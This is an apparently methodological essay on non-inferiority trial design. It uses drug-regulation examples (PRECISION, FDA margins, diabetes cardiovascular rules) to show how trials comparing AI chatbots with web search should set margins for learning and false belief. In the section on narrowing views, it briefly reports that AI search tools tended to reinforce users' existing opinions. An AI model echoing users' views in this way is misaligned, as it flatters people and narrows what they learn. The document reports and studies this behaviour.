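A large drug trial compared a suspect treatment with others that were also under suspicion. In September 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) after a placebo-controlled trial found that it increased heart problems. *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006) recounts that Pfizer announced that December that a trial of a related drug, celecoxib (Celebrex), had stopped for the same reason. The US Food and Drug Administration let celecoxib stay on the market but required a trial of its heart safety. According to *NSAID choice* (Reed and Nissen, 2019), the comparators had to be older painkillers from the same broad family, which also raise concerns about heart risk.

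The resulting trial, PRECISION, randomly assigned 24,081 patients with arthritis and an elevated risk of heart disease to celecoxib, naproxen or ibuprofen. Nobody received a placebo. The outcome was death from cardiovascular causes, a non-fatal heart attack or a non-fatal stroke. The investigators compared the drugs by their hazard ratio, the rate of these events on celecoxib divided by the rate on the other drug, so a ratio of 1 means equal risk.

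In Nissen (2016), celecoxib counted as non-inferior only if its estimated ratio was 1.12 or lower. The upper end of the 95% interval also had to be 1.33 or lower among all patients as assigned, and 1.40 or lower among patients while they were taking their drug. The investigators were therefore willing to accept results that did not rule out an increase in risk of up to a third.

| | Celecoxib | Naproxen | Ibuprofen |
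|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily dose | 209 mg | 852 mg | 2,045 mg |
| Patients with an event | 188 (2.3%) | 201 (2.5%) | 218 (2.7%) |
| Hazard ratio, celecoxib against this drug | | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 95% interval | | 0.76 to 1.13 | 0.70 to 1.04 |

The intervals, which Healio (2016) reported from the conference where the investigators presented the trial, lie well below 1.33. Celecoxib was non-inferior to both drugs, but the trial could not show that it was safe for the heart. On the ratio scale, the sum from the first section becomes a product:

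(celecoxib / placebo) = (celecoxib / naproxen) × (naproxen / placebo)

PRECISION would give the same result whether naproxen has no effect on heart risk or raises it by half. In the first case, the best estimate for celecoxib against placebo is 0.93 × 1.0 = 0.93, a slight reduction. In the second, it is 0.93 × 1.5 = 1.40.

*Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* describes a pooled analysis of six placebo-controlled trials of celecoxib, with 7,950 patients, in which the drug raised cardiovascular risk by 60% overall. At 400 mg twice a day, the risk was about three times that of placebo. At 400 mg once a day, it was only 10% higher, with an interval from a 40% reduction to a doubling. All of these doses are at least about twice the average in PRECISION. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* notes that the pooled trials did not include 200 mg once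 a day, the dose it says 80–90% of celecoxib patients take. PRECISION, the trial closest to that dose, had no placebo group, and it provides little evidence on how celecoxib at higher doses would compare with the other two drugs.

During the trial, 68.8% of patients also stopped taking their assigned drug, and 27.4% left follow-up. On average, patients took the drug for 20 months and were followed for 34. Stopping tends to make the groups more alike, which favours the new drug in a non-inferiority trial. If celecoxib raised the risk by 33% only while patients were taking it, and they took it for 60% of the follow-up period, the average increase would be about 20%, assuming their underlying risk stayed constant. Counting only events that occurred during treatment avoids this dilution. *Cardiorenal Safety of OTC Analgesics* gives the on-treatment rates as 1.7% for celecoxib, 1.8% for naproxen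 and 1.9% for ibuprofen, the same order as before. But patients who stay on a drug differ from those who stop, so this analysis loses some of the protection of random assignment.

There is also disagreement about how to describe such a result. *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims* uses PRECISION's margin to show that the usual labels are inconsistent, because they describe a small disadvantage neutrally and an equally small advantage favourably. By convention, celecoxib would be called non-inferior if its true hazard ratio against naproxen were 1.14, but superior if the ratio were 0.88, which is the same difference in the other direction.

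Still, PRECISION's comparison between drugs was useful for its patients, who needed a painkiller of this kind and had to choose one. It was much less informative for someone with mild pain who could do without. Comparing AI with search has the same limit, since the result is mainly useful for people who would have looked something up anyway.

### Where chat and search lead to different results

Even if search and chat affect factual knowledge equally, they may differ in how well people understand a subject, how many viewpoints they meet and how carefully they think. *Search or Chat?* measured two such outcomes. Its 194 participants listed arguments for and against a proposal, such as making students wear school uniforms, researched it with a search engine or a chatbot, and then listed arguments again. The researchers counted the new arguments in the second list. They also scored each participant's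 short explanation of their opinion from 0 to 4 for critical reasoning, based on its coherence and the perspectives it mentioned.

Searchers added an average of 2.58 arguments and scored 2.85 on critical reasoning, while chatbot users added 2.77 and scored 2.82. Neither difference was significant, but the trial was too small to show that the tools are equivalent. For new arguments, the published results imply an interval for the difference from about 0.19 standard deviations in favour of search to 0.37 in favour of chat. For critical reasoning, the interval runs from about 0.32 in favour of search to 0.24 in favour of chat. With a margin of 0.10, the trial would not establish non-inferiority on either outcome. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which would be very large for a few minutes of reading.

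The researchers also changed their measure of learning after seeing the data. They had planned to subtract the number of arguments in the first list from the number in the second, but most participants did not repeat their earlier arguments, so the subtraction made no sense. Counting new arguments instead is reasonable, but people who believed they should add to their first list may have written down arguments they already knew, and nobody can tell how many without a group that did no research. Chatbot users also spent longer on the task, an average of 479 seconds compared with 329, so they may have learned less per minute.

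Larger experiments find a disadvantage for chat. In the online and laboratory studies reported in *Search or Chat?*, with 10,462 participants in total, Melumad and Yun found that people who learned from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than those who used web search. The AI group's advice on the subject was also shallower, and other people were less likely to adopt it. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes another experiment, in which people researching a question with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people using a search engine but engaged with the material in less depth. Both results would make sense if reading and comparing several pages produces deeper understanding. School uniforms and bottled water may be too familiar for the difference to show, since most people already know the main arguments.

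Chat can also narrow the range of views people encounter. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) summarises experiments in which people using AI search asked for and read a narrower set of views than people using conventional search. When the AI expressed an opinion, it tended to reinforce what the user already thought. A quiz on agreed facts would not detect this effect.

The clearest advantage of chat is convenience, but the evidence for it is mixed. In two other experiments that Aral and colleagues summarise, AI search tools halved the time people needed, but in *Search or Chat?* the chatbot users were slower. People who used the faster tools were about as accurate as searchers when the AI was correct, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. The average result of such a trial therefore depends on how often the AI errs on the chosen questions. If the questions are all easy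 for the model, the trial could find no difference from search, even though users would accept a wrong answer if the AI gave one.

### AI answers on the search page

Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its results. Estimates of how often they appear vary widely. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026) and Agarwal and Sen (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026) recorded people's own searches. Aral and colleagues ran the same queries in two successive years, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026) submitted queries trending on Google.

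| Source | Queries | Date | Share with an AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | Fixed set drawn from real searches, run for the United States | 2024 | 42% |
| Aral and colleagues | The same set | 2025 | 67% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Searches by a panel of 900 American adults | March 2025 | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Searches by American desktop users of Chrome | January–February 2026 | 42% |
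| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | 55,393 trending queries in the United States | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |

Much of the variation probably comes from the type of query. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found a summary for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the others. Given the overall average of 13.7%, these rates imply that only about 8% of the trending queries were questions. If half the queries in a trial were questions, the same rates would give a summary on about 37% of results pages. Trials of knowledge give people questions to answer, so their search groups may see far more AI summaries than the average suggests. Political topics are an exception, because Google shows fewer summaries for them.

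The summaries reduce how often people click on search results. In Chapekis and colleagues' data, people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits to pages with one. Searches that produce a summary differ from those that don't, so these figures alone don't show that the summary caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen tested this with a browser extension that hid the summaries for a randomly chosen group. For queries that would normally produce a summary, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those whose summaries were hidden. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. People whose summaries were hidden were no less satisfied with their searches. The experiment did not measure what anyone learned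 or believed.

Summaries can also change opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on debated health topics, with either no AI summary or one that stressed benefits or harms. The summaries moved attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation in the direction they argued. Those stressing harms also shifted support for related policies (*d* = 0.23), but those stressing benefits had no detectable effect on it. Real summaries may be more balanced, and people using a live search engine can run another search. Even so, the experiment shows that a summary can change attitudes by more than many margins a trial might use.

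The summaries are also not always faithful to their sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split them into 98,020 claims and compared these with the cited pages. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the retrieved text did not address another 7.0%. A claim without support on the cited page may still be true, so the combined 11% is not an error rate. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found the cited sources more credible than the other first-page results, while Aral and colleagues, using a different rating system, found them less credible.

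AI in the search group makes the two groups in a non-inferiority trial more alike, as patients who stopped their drug did in PRECISION. Suppose that a chatbot raises false belief by 0.12 standard deviations compared with search without AI, and that 60% of the search group's answers come from AI summaries that are just as misleading as the chatbot. False belief in the search group then rises by 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072, and the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.048. With a margin of 0.10, a sufficiently large trial would find the chatbot non-inferior to search as it is today, but not to search without AI.

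### Three versions of search

"Search" can therefore mean search without AI, search as it is on the day of the trial, or a saved version from an earlier date. A trial's report needs to specify which one the trial used.

Search without AI gives the cleanest comparison between an AI's answer and a list of links, and it is easy to arrange. Built In's *How to Hide Google AI Overviews From Your Search Results* describes Google's "Web" filter and browser extensions that remove the summary but keep the ordinary links. Agarwal and Sen's extension also moved the other results up to fill the gap, and participants generally did not realise what the experiment had changed. *Search or Chat?* instead built its own search page on results from Brave, another search engine. Fewer and fewer people search without AI, however, so the result applies less and less to the choice people now face. Search without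 AI is still the right comparator for asking how the spread of AI answers has affected beliefs, at least among people who would otherwise have searched.

Search as it is today is the right comparator for someone deciding this week between Google and a chatbot, so the difference of 0.048 in the example above is the one that matters to them. But this comparator varies by place and changes over time. In 2025, Aral and colleagues found no AI Overviews in France or Turkey and only 7.4% of queries with them in Iceland, so an international trial could have quite different search groups in different countries. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Covid-19 queries with a summary rose from 1% to 66%, even though the queries were identical. Over a shorter period, *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) repeated health queries during May 2026 and found only minor differences within each country.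 A trial lasting a few weeks may therefore have a fairly constant comparator, while two trials a year apart may have different ones, even if both call it "Google Search". Researchers should save each results page, including the text of any summary, and record what participants clicked on.

A frozen version of search gives everyone the same saved results and web pages. Researchers can compare this year's chatbot and next year's against the same search results, so a change in the study's findings cannot come from a change in search. They can also keep misleading results that search engines have since removed. However, a frozen version is less realistic and flexible, because participants can only use queries for which the researchers have saved results, and old pages may give wrong answers when the facts have changed.

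Researchers have to save the search results people see at the time of a study, because filtering later results by date does not recreate them. When Elsweiler and colleagues returned to 17 false articles from Aslett's fifth experiment more than two years later, they had to recover nine from an archive because they were no longer online. They then ran new searches about the articles and kept only results published on or before each article's original date. Even so, the news sites in the results had average reliability scores of about 94 to 95 out of 100, compared with about 83 to 87 in the original data. Elsweiler and colleagues suspect that misleading pages had disappeared or dropped in the rankings. Part of the difference could also come from the method, since they used Bing instead of Google and had a language model write the queries.

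If the budget allows, a trial can compare the chatbot with both search without AI and search as it is today. The difference between the two search groups measures how AI summaries affect beliefs, which Agarwal and Sen's field experiment left open. In the invented example, the chatbot would raise false belief by 0.12 compared with search without AI, and adding summaries to search would raise it by 0.072. Readers could then see that the chatbot's result was close to that of today's search mainly because search had become more misleading.

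## Setting a margin for a benefit that must be kept

Whichever version of search a trial uses, its researchers have to decide how much less chatbot users may learn than searchers before the chatbot counts as worse. This margin should depend on how much search itself teaches. Suppose searching raises knowledge by 0.10 standard deviations compared with looking nothing up, and the researchers choose a margin of 0.15. A chatbot that taught people nothing would fall short of search by only 0.10, so a large enough trial would find it non-inferior. Drug regulators developed their method for choosing margins largely to prevent this mistake.

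### M1 and M2

The method uses two quantities from *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies seeking its approval. M1 is the whole effect, compared with placebo or no treatment, that researchers assume the comparator has in the new trial. They estimate it from earlier evidence. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that they judge acceptable, based on what matters to patients. M2 cannot be larger than M1, even if the comparator's effect is so small that losing all of it would seem unimportant.

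A trial that rules out a loss as large as M1 shows that the new drug has some effect, and one that rules out a loss as large as M2 shows that it keeps enough of the old drug's effect. The FDA is strict about M1 because missing it is like failing to beat a placebo. It may accept a trial that narrowly misses M2, such as one that rules out a loss of 52% when the plan was to rule out 50%. The FDA's guidance covers only benefits, so margins for harm need separate reasoning.

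### The fixed-margin method

The usual way to get from earlier evidence to a margin has four steps.

1. Pool the earlier trials that compared the comparator with placebo, which gives an average effect and a 95% interval around it.
2. Take the end of that interval nearest to zero as M1.
3. Decide what share of M1 the new treatment must keep. The remainder is M2, the margin.
4. Run the new trial and check whether its own 95% interval rules out a loss as large as M2.

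If *q* is the share to be kept and SE_old is the standard error of the pooled estimate (a measure of its uncertainty), then

M1 = pooled estimate − 1.96 × SE_old

M2 = (1 − *q*) × M1

Statisticians also call this the 95%-95% method, because it uses one 95% interval from the old trials and another from the new one. Taking the lower limit in step 2 guards against the old trials having overestimated the effect by chance. If the old trials' results differ by more than chance would explain, researchers should allow for that variation when pooling them, which widens the interval and lowers M1. With only one earlier trial, nobody can tell how much the effect varies between trials, and the FDA suggests that a cautious researcher could use a 99% interval instead.

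The agency's own example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, which was compared with an older clot-dissolving drug, streptokinase. In the pooled placebo-controlled trials, streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1 points. The agency decided that a new drug must keep at least half of this benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The new trial, INJECT, had to rule out a death rate on reteplase more than 1.05 points higher than on streptokinase. It did, and the agency approved the drug.

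The European Medicines Agency gives an invented example in its draft. In the old trials, the comparator beat placebo by an estimated 13 points, with an interval from 10 to 16, so M1 is 10. A margin of 4 preserves (10 − 4) / 10 = 60% of the benefit. The 60% is cautious because, if the comparator's true advantage is 13, a drug that is 4 points worse keeps 9 / 13, or 69%. In the new trial, the new drug scores 5 points higher than the comparator, with an interval from −1 to 11. The lower limit is above −4, so the drug passes.

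### The synthesis method

Researchers can instead combine the old and new trials in a single calculation, using the sum from the first section. In the European example, the new drug's advantage over placebo is 5 + 13 = 18. Researchers can specify in advance what share of the comparator's effect the new drug must keep, but they never set a margin in points.

The fixed-margin method can be written in the same form, and the two methods then differ only in how they combine the uncertainty of the old trials with that of the new one:

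fixed margin: SE = SE_old + SE_new

synthesis: SE = √(SE_old² + SE_new²)

The fixed-margin method gives a wider interval than the synthesis method because the sum of two standard errors is always larger than the square root of the sum of their squares. The European draft's standard errors are 1.53 and 3.06. The fixed-margin method adds them to get 4.59, which gives an interval of 9.0 to 27.0 for the new drug's effect over placebo. The synthesis method combines them to get 3.42, which gives an interval of 11.3 to 24.7.

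The fixed-margin method is more cautious because it allows for the possibility that the old trials overestimated the comparator's effect and the new trial also overestimated the new drug's. Errors in separate trials are independent, so the chance that both intervals miss in the unfavourable direction is only 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes (2025), in *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives*, point out that the extra caution shrinks towards zero as the old evidence becomes more precise. This leaves little protection if the old trials were large and the comparator has since become less effective.

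The FDA generally wants the fixed-margin method for M1 but accepts the synthesis method for M2. EFSPI (2025), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, reviewed the agency's 2010 draft and objected to stating the hypothesis in terms of M1. It considered M1 "simply a nuisance parameter", a quantity needed for the calculation but of no interest in itself. That is reasonable for a drug whose benefit nobody doubts. But in research on beliefs, people often dispute whether search helps at all, so researchers should report search's estimated effect whichever method they use.

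Sometimes both methods lead to the same conclusion. Six placebo-controlled trials of warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, gave a pooled risk ratio of 0.361, with an upper limit of 0.527. Going without warfarin multiplied the risk by at least 1 / 0.527 = 1.90, which was M1. Keeping half of the effect on a logarithmic scale made M2 √1.90 = 1.38. A trial of a newer drug, ximelagatran, found a risk 1.39 times that on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The difference from warfarin was not significant, but the upper limit exceeded both M2 and M1, so the comparison did not show that ximelagatran kept half of warfarin's effect, or even that it was better than placebo. The synthesis method also failed to show that ximelagatran kept half of the effect.

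### The constancy assumption

Both methods depend on the constancy assumption, that the comparator still works as well as it did in the earlier trials. Nobody can check this directly in a trial without a placebo group. If M1 is 10 points but the comparator's true effect has fallen to 8, ruling out a loss of 5 points shows that the new drug has an effect of at least 3. The new drug may then keep only 3/8, or 38%, of the comparator's benefit rather than the planned half. If the comparator's effect has fallen to 4, the same result doesn't show that the new drug works at all.

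Differences in patients, doses, accompanying treatments, outcome measures or length of follow-up can all make the assumption false. ACE inhibitors, for example, reduced deaths from heart failure in trials run before doctors routinely prescribed beta blockers, and the FDA notes that nobody knows whether the same benefit remains when patients take both. *COVID-19 vaccine trials* describes a hypothetical vaccine that is 95% effective over two months but 88% effective over six, so a margin based on the two-month figure would be too wide for a six-month trial.

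Effects also tend to shrink as trials accumulate. Duro, Julious and Ren (2022), in *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews*, used 2,489 placebo-controlled trials in 236 pooled analyses to test how well the earlier trials in each analysis predicted the latest one. They conclude that the latest effect is about 12% smaller than the earlier average, with an interval from 24% smaller to 1% larger, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Some of it may arise because journals prefer to publish striking early results, but an inflated early estimate makes M1 too large just as a real decline does.

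Whether an effect is constant can also depend on how researchers express it. Death rates among heart-attack patients on placebo were falling, so even if streptokinase prevented the same fraction of deaths, it saved fewer lives per hundred patients. The FDA therefore switched to ratios for later drugs of this kind. Knowledge scores have the same problem. Suppose that searching closes a third of the gap between what people know and a perfect score. People who start at 40% correct gain 20 points, and people who start at 70% gain 10. A margin of 10 points would preserve half the benefit for the first group and none of it for the second. Researchers have not established whether the gain in points or the share of the gap closed is more stable for search.

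Researchers who know of a reason to doubt constancy can lower M1 before they decide what share of it to keep. The FDA advises against automatic reductions, such as halving M1, and asks researchers to base any reduction on specific concerns, backed by data where possible.

### How much of the benefit to keep

By convention, the new treatment must keep half of the comparator's benefit. *Interpretation of active-control randomised trials* notes that some researchers want a higher share, and that the scale used to calculate it is arbitrary. The choice of scale can greatly change the requirement. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues discuss cabotegravir, an injected drug that prevents an estimated 92.8% of HIV infections among women in sub-Saharan Africa. Half of that is 46.4%, but keeping half on the usual logarithmic scale means that a new drug must prevent 73.2%. They suggest that a fixed minimum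 may serve public health better when the comparator is this good. If a drug had to prevent at least 30% of infections, the minimum used in earlier placebo-controlled trials, a cheaper or more convenient drug could succeed while keeping only 13.6% of cabotegravir's effect on the logarithmic scale. The equivalent for chatbots would be a minimum gain in knowledge over looking nothing up, regardless of how well search performs.

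The European Medicines Agency warns that preserving a set share of a drug's effect does not by itself justify a margin clinically. If a drug has a very large effect, losing half of it may do serious harm. Researchers have to say what the loss would mean for patients. In studies of knowledge, they can express the loss in quiz questions. If scores on a ten-question quiz have a standard deviation of 2, a margin of 0.10 standard deviations allows chatbot users to get 0.2 fewer questions right on average, or one fewer correct answer for every five people. That may be acceptable for general political knowledge but not for a question about the deadline for registering to vote.

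The European draft also rejects choosing a margin because it is affordable. Small margins require large trials, so researchers may be tempted to choose a margin that fits their budget. If no feasible trial can rule out a loss that matters, the agency wants researchers to acknowledge that they can't demonstrate the claim to the expected standard. The FDA is more accommodating and says that large heart trials rarely have to show that a treatment keeps more than half of the benefit, even where a higher share might be clinically reasonable, because the trials would become too large. The European position is easier to follow in research on beliefs, because recruiting another thousand online volunteers costs far less than recruiting another thousand heart patients.

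The regulators also differ on whether other advantages justify a wider margin. The FDA allows one if the new drug is, for example, safer. The European draft does not accept assumed advantages as a reason for a wider margin when researchers plan the trial, and recommends testing them separately. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, chatbot users spent an average of 17.9 minutes on their research and searchers 19.8. Reporting time and knowledge as separate results makes it easier for readers to judge whether faster answers would make up for slightly less learning.

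Many medical researchers give no reason for their margin. *Non-inferiority trials* reviewed 168 reports in major medical journals, of which 98% stated a margin but only 45% justified it. Just 8% based it on preserving part of the comparator's effect in earlier trials. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* found an explanation for 115 of 273 margins, and 47 of those used earlier evidence on the comparator. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, companies considered the definition of M2 in the FDA's 2010 draft guidance vague and subjective, but the final version kept it.

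### What could supply M1 for search

To estimate M1 for search, researchers need trials in which one group searches and another looks nothing up. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two such experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, which randomly assigned nationally representative samples of Americans to ChatGPT, Google Search or no outside help. M1 can be estimated from the difference between the Google Search group and the group with no outside help.

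Luettgau and colleagues provide a less direct estimate. Each participant researched two of four British political topics, and the other two served as a comparison. Research widened the gap between agreement with true statements and agreement with false ones by 0.26 (interval 0.19 to 0.32) in the units of their statistical model, which are not standard deviations. Following the steps above, M1 would be 0.19, and keeping half would give a margin of 0.095. But the estimate averages over people who used chatbots and people who used search. The search group used search without AI, so even a separate estimate for them might not hold for today's search.

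Other studies show how the effect of search could vary. *Detecting, Understanding and Supporting Everyday Learning in Web Search* (2018) tested 500 people before and after they searched on one of ten subjects, and those who knew less about their subject learned more. In *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023), students judged headlines, were asked to check them online, and judged them again. Searching helped them confirm true headlines more than it helped them reject false ones, and some students never searched at all. Neither study had a group that did not search, so these before-and-after gains can't serve as M1, but they suggest that M1 depends on how familiar the topic is, whether the statements are true, and how many people in the search group actually search. Aslett found that people judged fresh false news stories less accurately after searching,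 so for those stories there is no benefit to preserve.

### From a pooled estimate to a margin

Suppose four earlier trials, all on established political facts, compared searching with looking nothing up. The figures are invented and are given in standard deviations of a knowledge score.

| Trial | Gain from searching | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.08 |
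| D | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The trials' results differ no more than chance would explain. Weighting each trial by its precision gives a pooled gain of 0.27 with a standard error of 0.03, so the interval runs from 0.21 to 0.33, and M1 is its lower end, 0.21.

These trials tested people right after they searched, but the new trial will test them a week later. If two of the earlier trials also retested people after a week and found that 80% of the gain remained, that is a specific reason to lower M1 to 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.17. Requiring the chatbot to keep at least half of this gain gives a margin of about 0.08. If the chatbot and search are equally good, a trial needs about 3,300 people per group for a 90% chance of showing non-inferiority with this margin.

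In the new trial, chatbot users know 0.04 less than searchers, with an interval for the difference from −0.09 to 0.01. Because −0.09 is beyond the margin of −0.08, the chatbot fails by the fixed-margin method. The synthesis method uses the pooled estimate itself, which after a week is 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.216, with a standard error of 0.024. Half of that gain minus the observed shortfall is 0.108 − 0.04 = 0.068. The lower limit is about 0.01, which is above zero, so by this method the chatbot keeps at least half of the benefit. Researchers who chose between the methods after seeing these data could report either conclusion, so they need to commit to a method beforehand.

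### When there is no stable M1

A fifth trial, on fresh rumours, might find that searching lowered accuracy by 0.10, with a standard error of 0.06. Pooling all five trials with a method that allows for real differences between them would give an average gain of 0.21, but the interval would now run from 0.05 to 0.36. M1 would fall to 0.05 even before any allowance for the week's delay, and keeping half of that would leave a margin of about 0.026. A trial using that margin would need roughly 30,000 people per group to have the same chance of success.

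The FDA describes a real case of this kind, in which six large trials compared aspirin with placebo in people who had survived a heart attack. Five favoured aspirin, but in the largest, 10.9% of patients on aspirin died compared with 9.7% on placebo. The pooled risk ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08, so the trials did not establish that aspirin prevented deaths in these patients, and researchers could not set a margin. The agency considered it invalid to drop the largest trial merely because its result was different. For search, researchers could leave out the rumour trial if their new trial covers only established facts and they set that limit before looking at the results. They would then have to limit their conclusion to established facts.

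Sometimes the comparator's effect is so large that rough evidence is enough to set a margin. There are no placebo-controlled trials of antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia, but in two large sets of older records, 31% and 41% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of those who received antibiotics. The FDA accepts a margin of about 10 percentage points on this basis. It would not accept a margin of 15 points based on historical cure rates of 40% without treatment and 55% with it, because a different definition of the disease could produce a gap of that size. Some knowledge questions are like the pneumonia case. If hardly anyone knows the answer to a four-option question, about 25% of people who look nothing up will guess it correctly. If the figure for searchers is regularly 85%, search clearly has a large effect on that question. Most agreement ratings for familiar political claims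 don't show such a large difference.

Otherwise, researchers can try to show that the chatbot is better than search, which requires no M1, or they can add a third group that looks nothing up. The European Medicines Agency says that a three-group trial may be necessary when the comparator's effect varies. Such a trial measures the effect of search with the same topics, population and search engine as the comparison with the chatbot, so it doesn't rely on the constancy assumption. If searchers gain 0.20 over the third group and chatbot users gain 0.16, the best estimate is that the chatbot keeps 80% of the benefit. If searchers gain nothing, there is no benefit to keep, and researchers should judge the chatbot by its difference from the third group.

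## Setting a margin for a harm that must be ruled out

A chatbot can preserve most of what people learn from search and still leave more of them believing something false. That harm needs its own margin, which can't be set as a fraction of search's effect, as it can for a benefit. Suppose searching raises belief in false statements by 0.20 standard deviations compared with looking nothing up. Search then has no benefit to preserve, and a margin of half its effect would let the chatbot add another 0.10. The margin would permit even more additional harm if search were more misleading. If search had no effect on false belief, the margin would be zero, and only a chatbot that was better than search could pass.

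When search lowers false belief, researchers can require a chatbot to preserve part of that reduction, but they still have to decide how many additional false beliefs are tolerable. For safety comparisons, the European Medicines Agency asks for a margin justified clinically, for example by the increase in risk that would be acceptable. It also regards the best available treatment as the comparator of most interest. In studies of beliefs, that is a reason not to compare a chatbot with a version of search known to give poor results.

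### The 2008 rule for diabetes drugs

Drugs for type 2 diabetes are approved because they lower blood sugar. Lowering blood sugar reduces damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys, but it is not a useful predictor of a drug's effect on heart attacks and strokes, as Yanoff explained in *History of the 2008 Cardiovascular Guidance* (2018), a presentation to the FDA's outside advisers. A drug could therefore be approved and still harm the heart.

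Several findings suggested that some drugs did. One finding in the FDA's (2018) history of the rule concerned muraglitazar, an experimental drug. In its trials, 1.47% of patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67% of those on placebo or another diabetes drug. A pooled analysis of 42 trials then suggested that rosiglitazone, which doctors were already prescribing, raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. The rosiglitazone findings helped prompt the rule, but according to *Narrative review of data supporting alternate first-line therapies over metformin*, they were refuted in 2013.

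In July 2008, most members of an FDA advisory committee thought that trials of new diabetes drugs should rule out a cardiovascular risk ratio above a limit between 1.2 and 1.4. That December, the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two limits on the ratio of risk with the new drug to risk in the control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% interval had to be below 1.8. If it fell between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

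The FDA also told companies to consider the estimate itself, because an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval were below 1.8. The interval for a ratio extends by the same factor above and below the estimate, so an estimate of 1.5 with an upper end of 1.8 (1.5 × 1.2) has a lower end of 1.25 (1.5 / 1.2). A drug with the same estimate and an upper end just below 1.8 would meet the limit even though the data showed that it raised the risk by at least a quarter.

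The reason for having two limits seems to be that a strict one requires many patients. Yanoff's slides give the numbers needed for a 90% chance of success if the drug doesn't affect risk.

| Risk ratio to rule out | Events needed | Patient-years, if 3% of patients have an event each year | Highest estimate that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 2,933 | 1.32 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 | 1.26 |
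| 1.5 | 256 | 8,533 | 1.17 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 | 1.11 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 154,233 | 1.04 |

With two groups of equal size, the number of events follows from a short formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

events ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

Tightening the margin from 1.8 to 1.3 takes five times as many events. The two-step rule let patients get a new drug based on the weaker evidence while the company collected the stronger evidence.

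At the 3% annual rate in the table, a ratio of 1.3 means 9 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients per year, a figure the guidance does not calculate. A drug that harmful would pass only about one time in 40. Among patients at low risk, the same ratio would mean far fewer extra events. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, draw on limits from aviation, nuclear power and other industries to propose how to set limits for advanced AI. They recommend stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

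### What the rule found and what it cost

Nearly all of the resulting trials compared the new drug with a placebo, with both groups also receiving standard care. They therefore put an upper limit on the risk that the drug added. PRECISION could not do this because everyone in it took a painkiller suspected of causing harm. The closest equivalent for chatbots is to compare people who have access to one with people who keep to their usual sources without AI.

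By 2018, eight drugs had completed such a trial. None had raised the risk of the main cardiovascular events, and some had lowered it. Semaglutide's trial, with 3,297 patients, was designed to rule out a ratio of 1.8 before approval. The estimated ratio was 0.74, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.95, so the drug also met the stricter limit.

The trials also found harms that the limits did not cover. Semaglutide's trial recorded retinal damage in 50 patients on the drug and 29 on placebo. Saxagliptin had a ratio of 1.00 for the main outcome, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.12. However, 289 patients on it went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo. In *Review of Design and Results of Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (2018), a presentation to the same advisers, Condarco and Niyyati note that the earlier, smaller trials had not revealed these problems. A trial large enough to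 rule out one harm can therefore reveal others if its researchers measure them.

Complying with the rule took many trials and patients. *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure* reports that more than 160,000 patients had enrolled in these trials since 2008. *Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials in Type 2 Diabetes* (2018) counted 9 trials that had reported results, 13 under way and 4 that had ended early. In October 2018, the advisory committee voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring evidence against excess cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, whether or not there were signs of harm. The FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record that a majority wanted to replace the two steps, and many members favoured a single limit before approval, such as 1.5.

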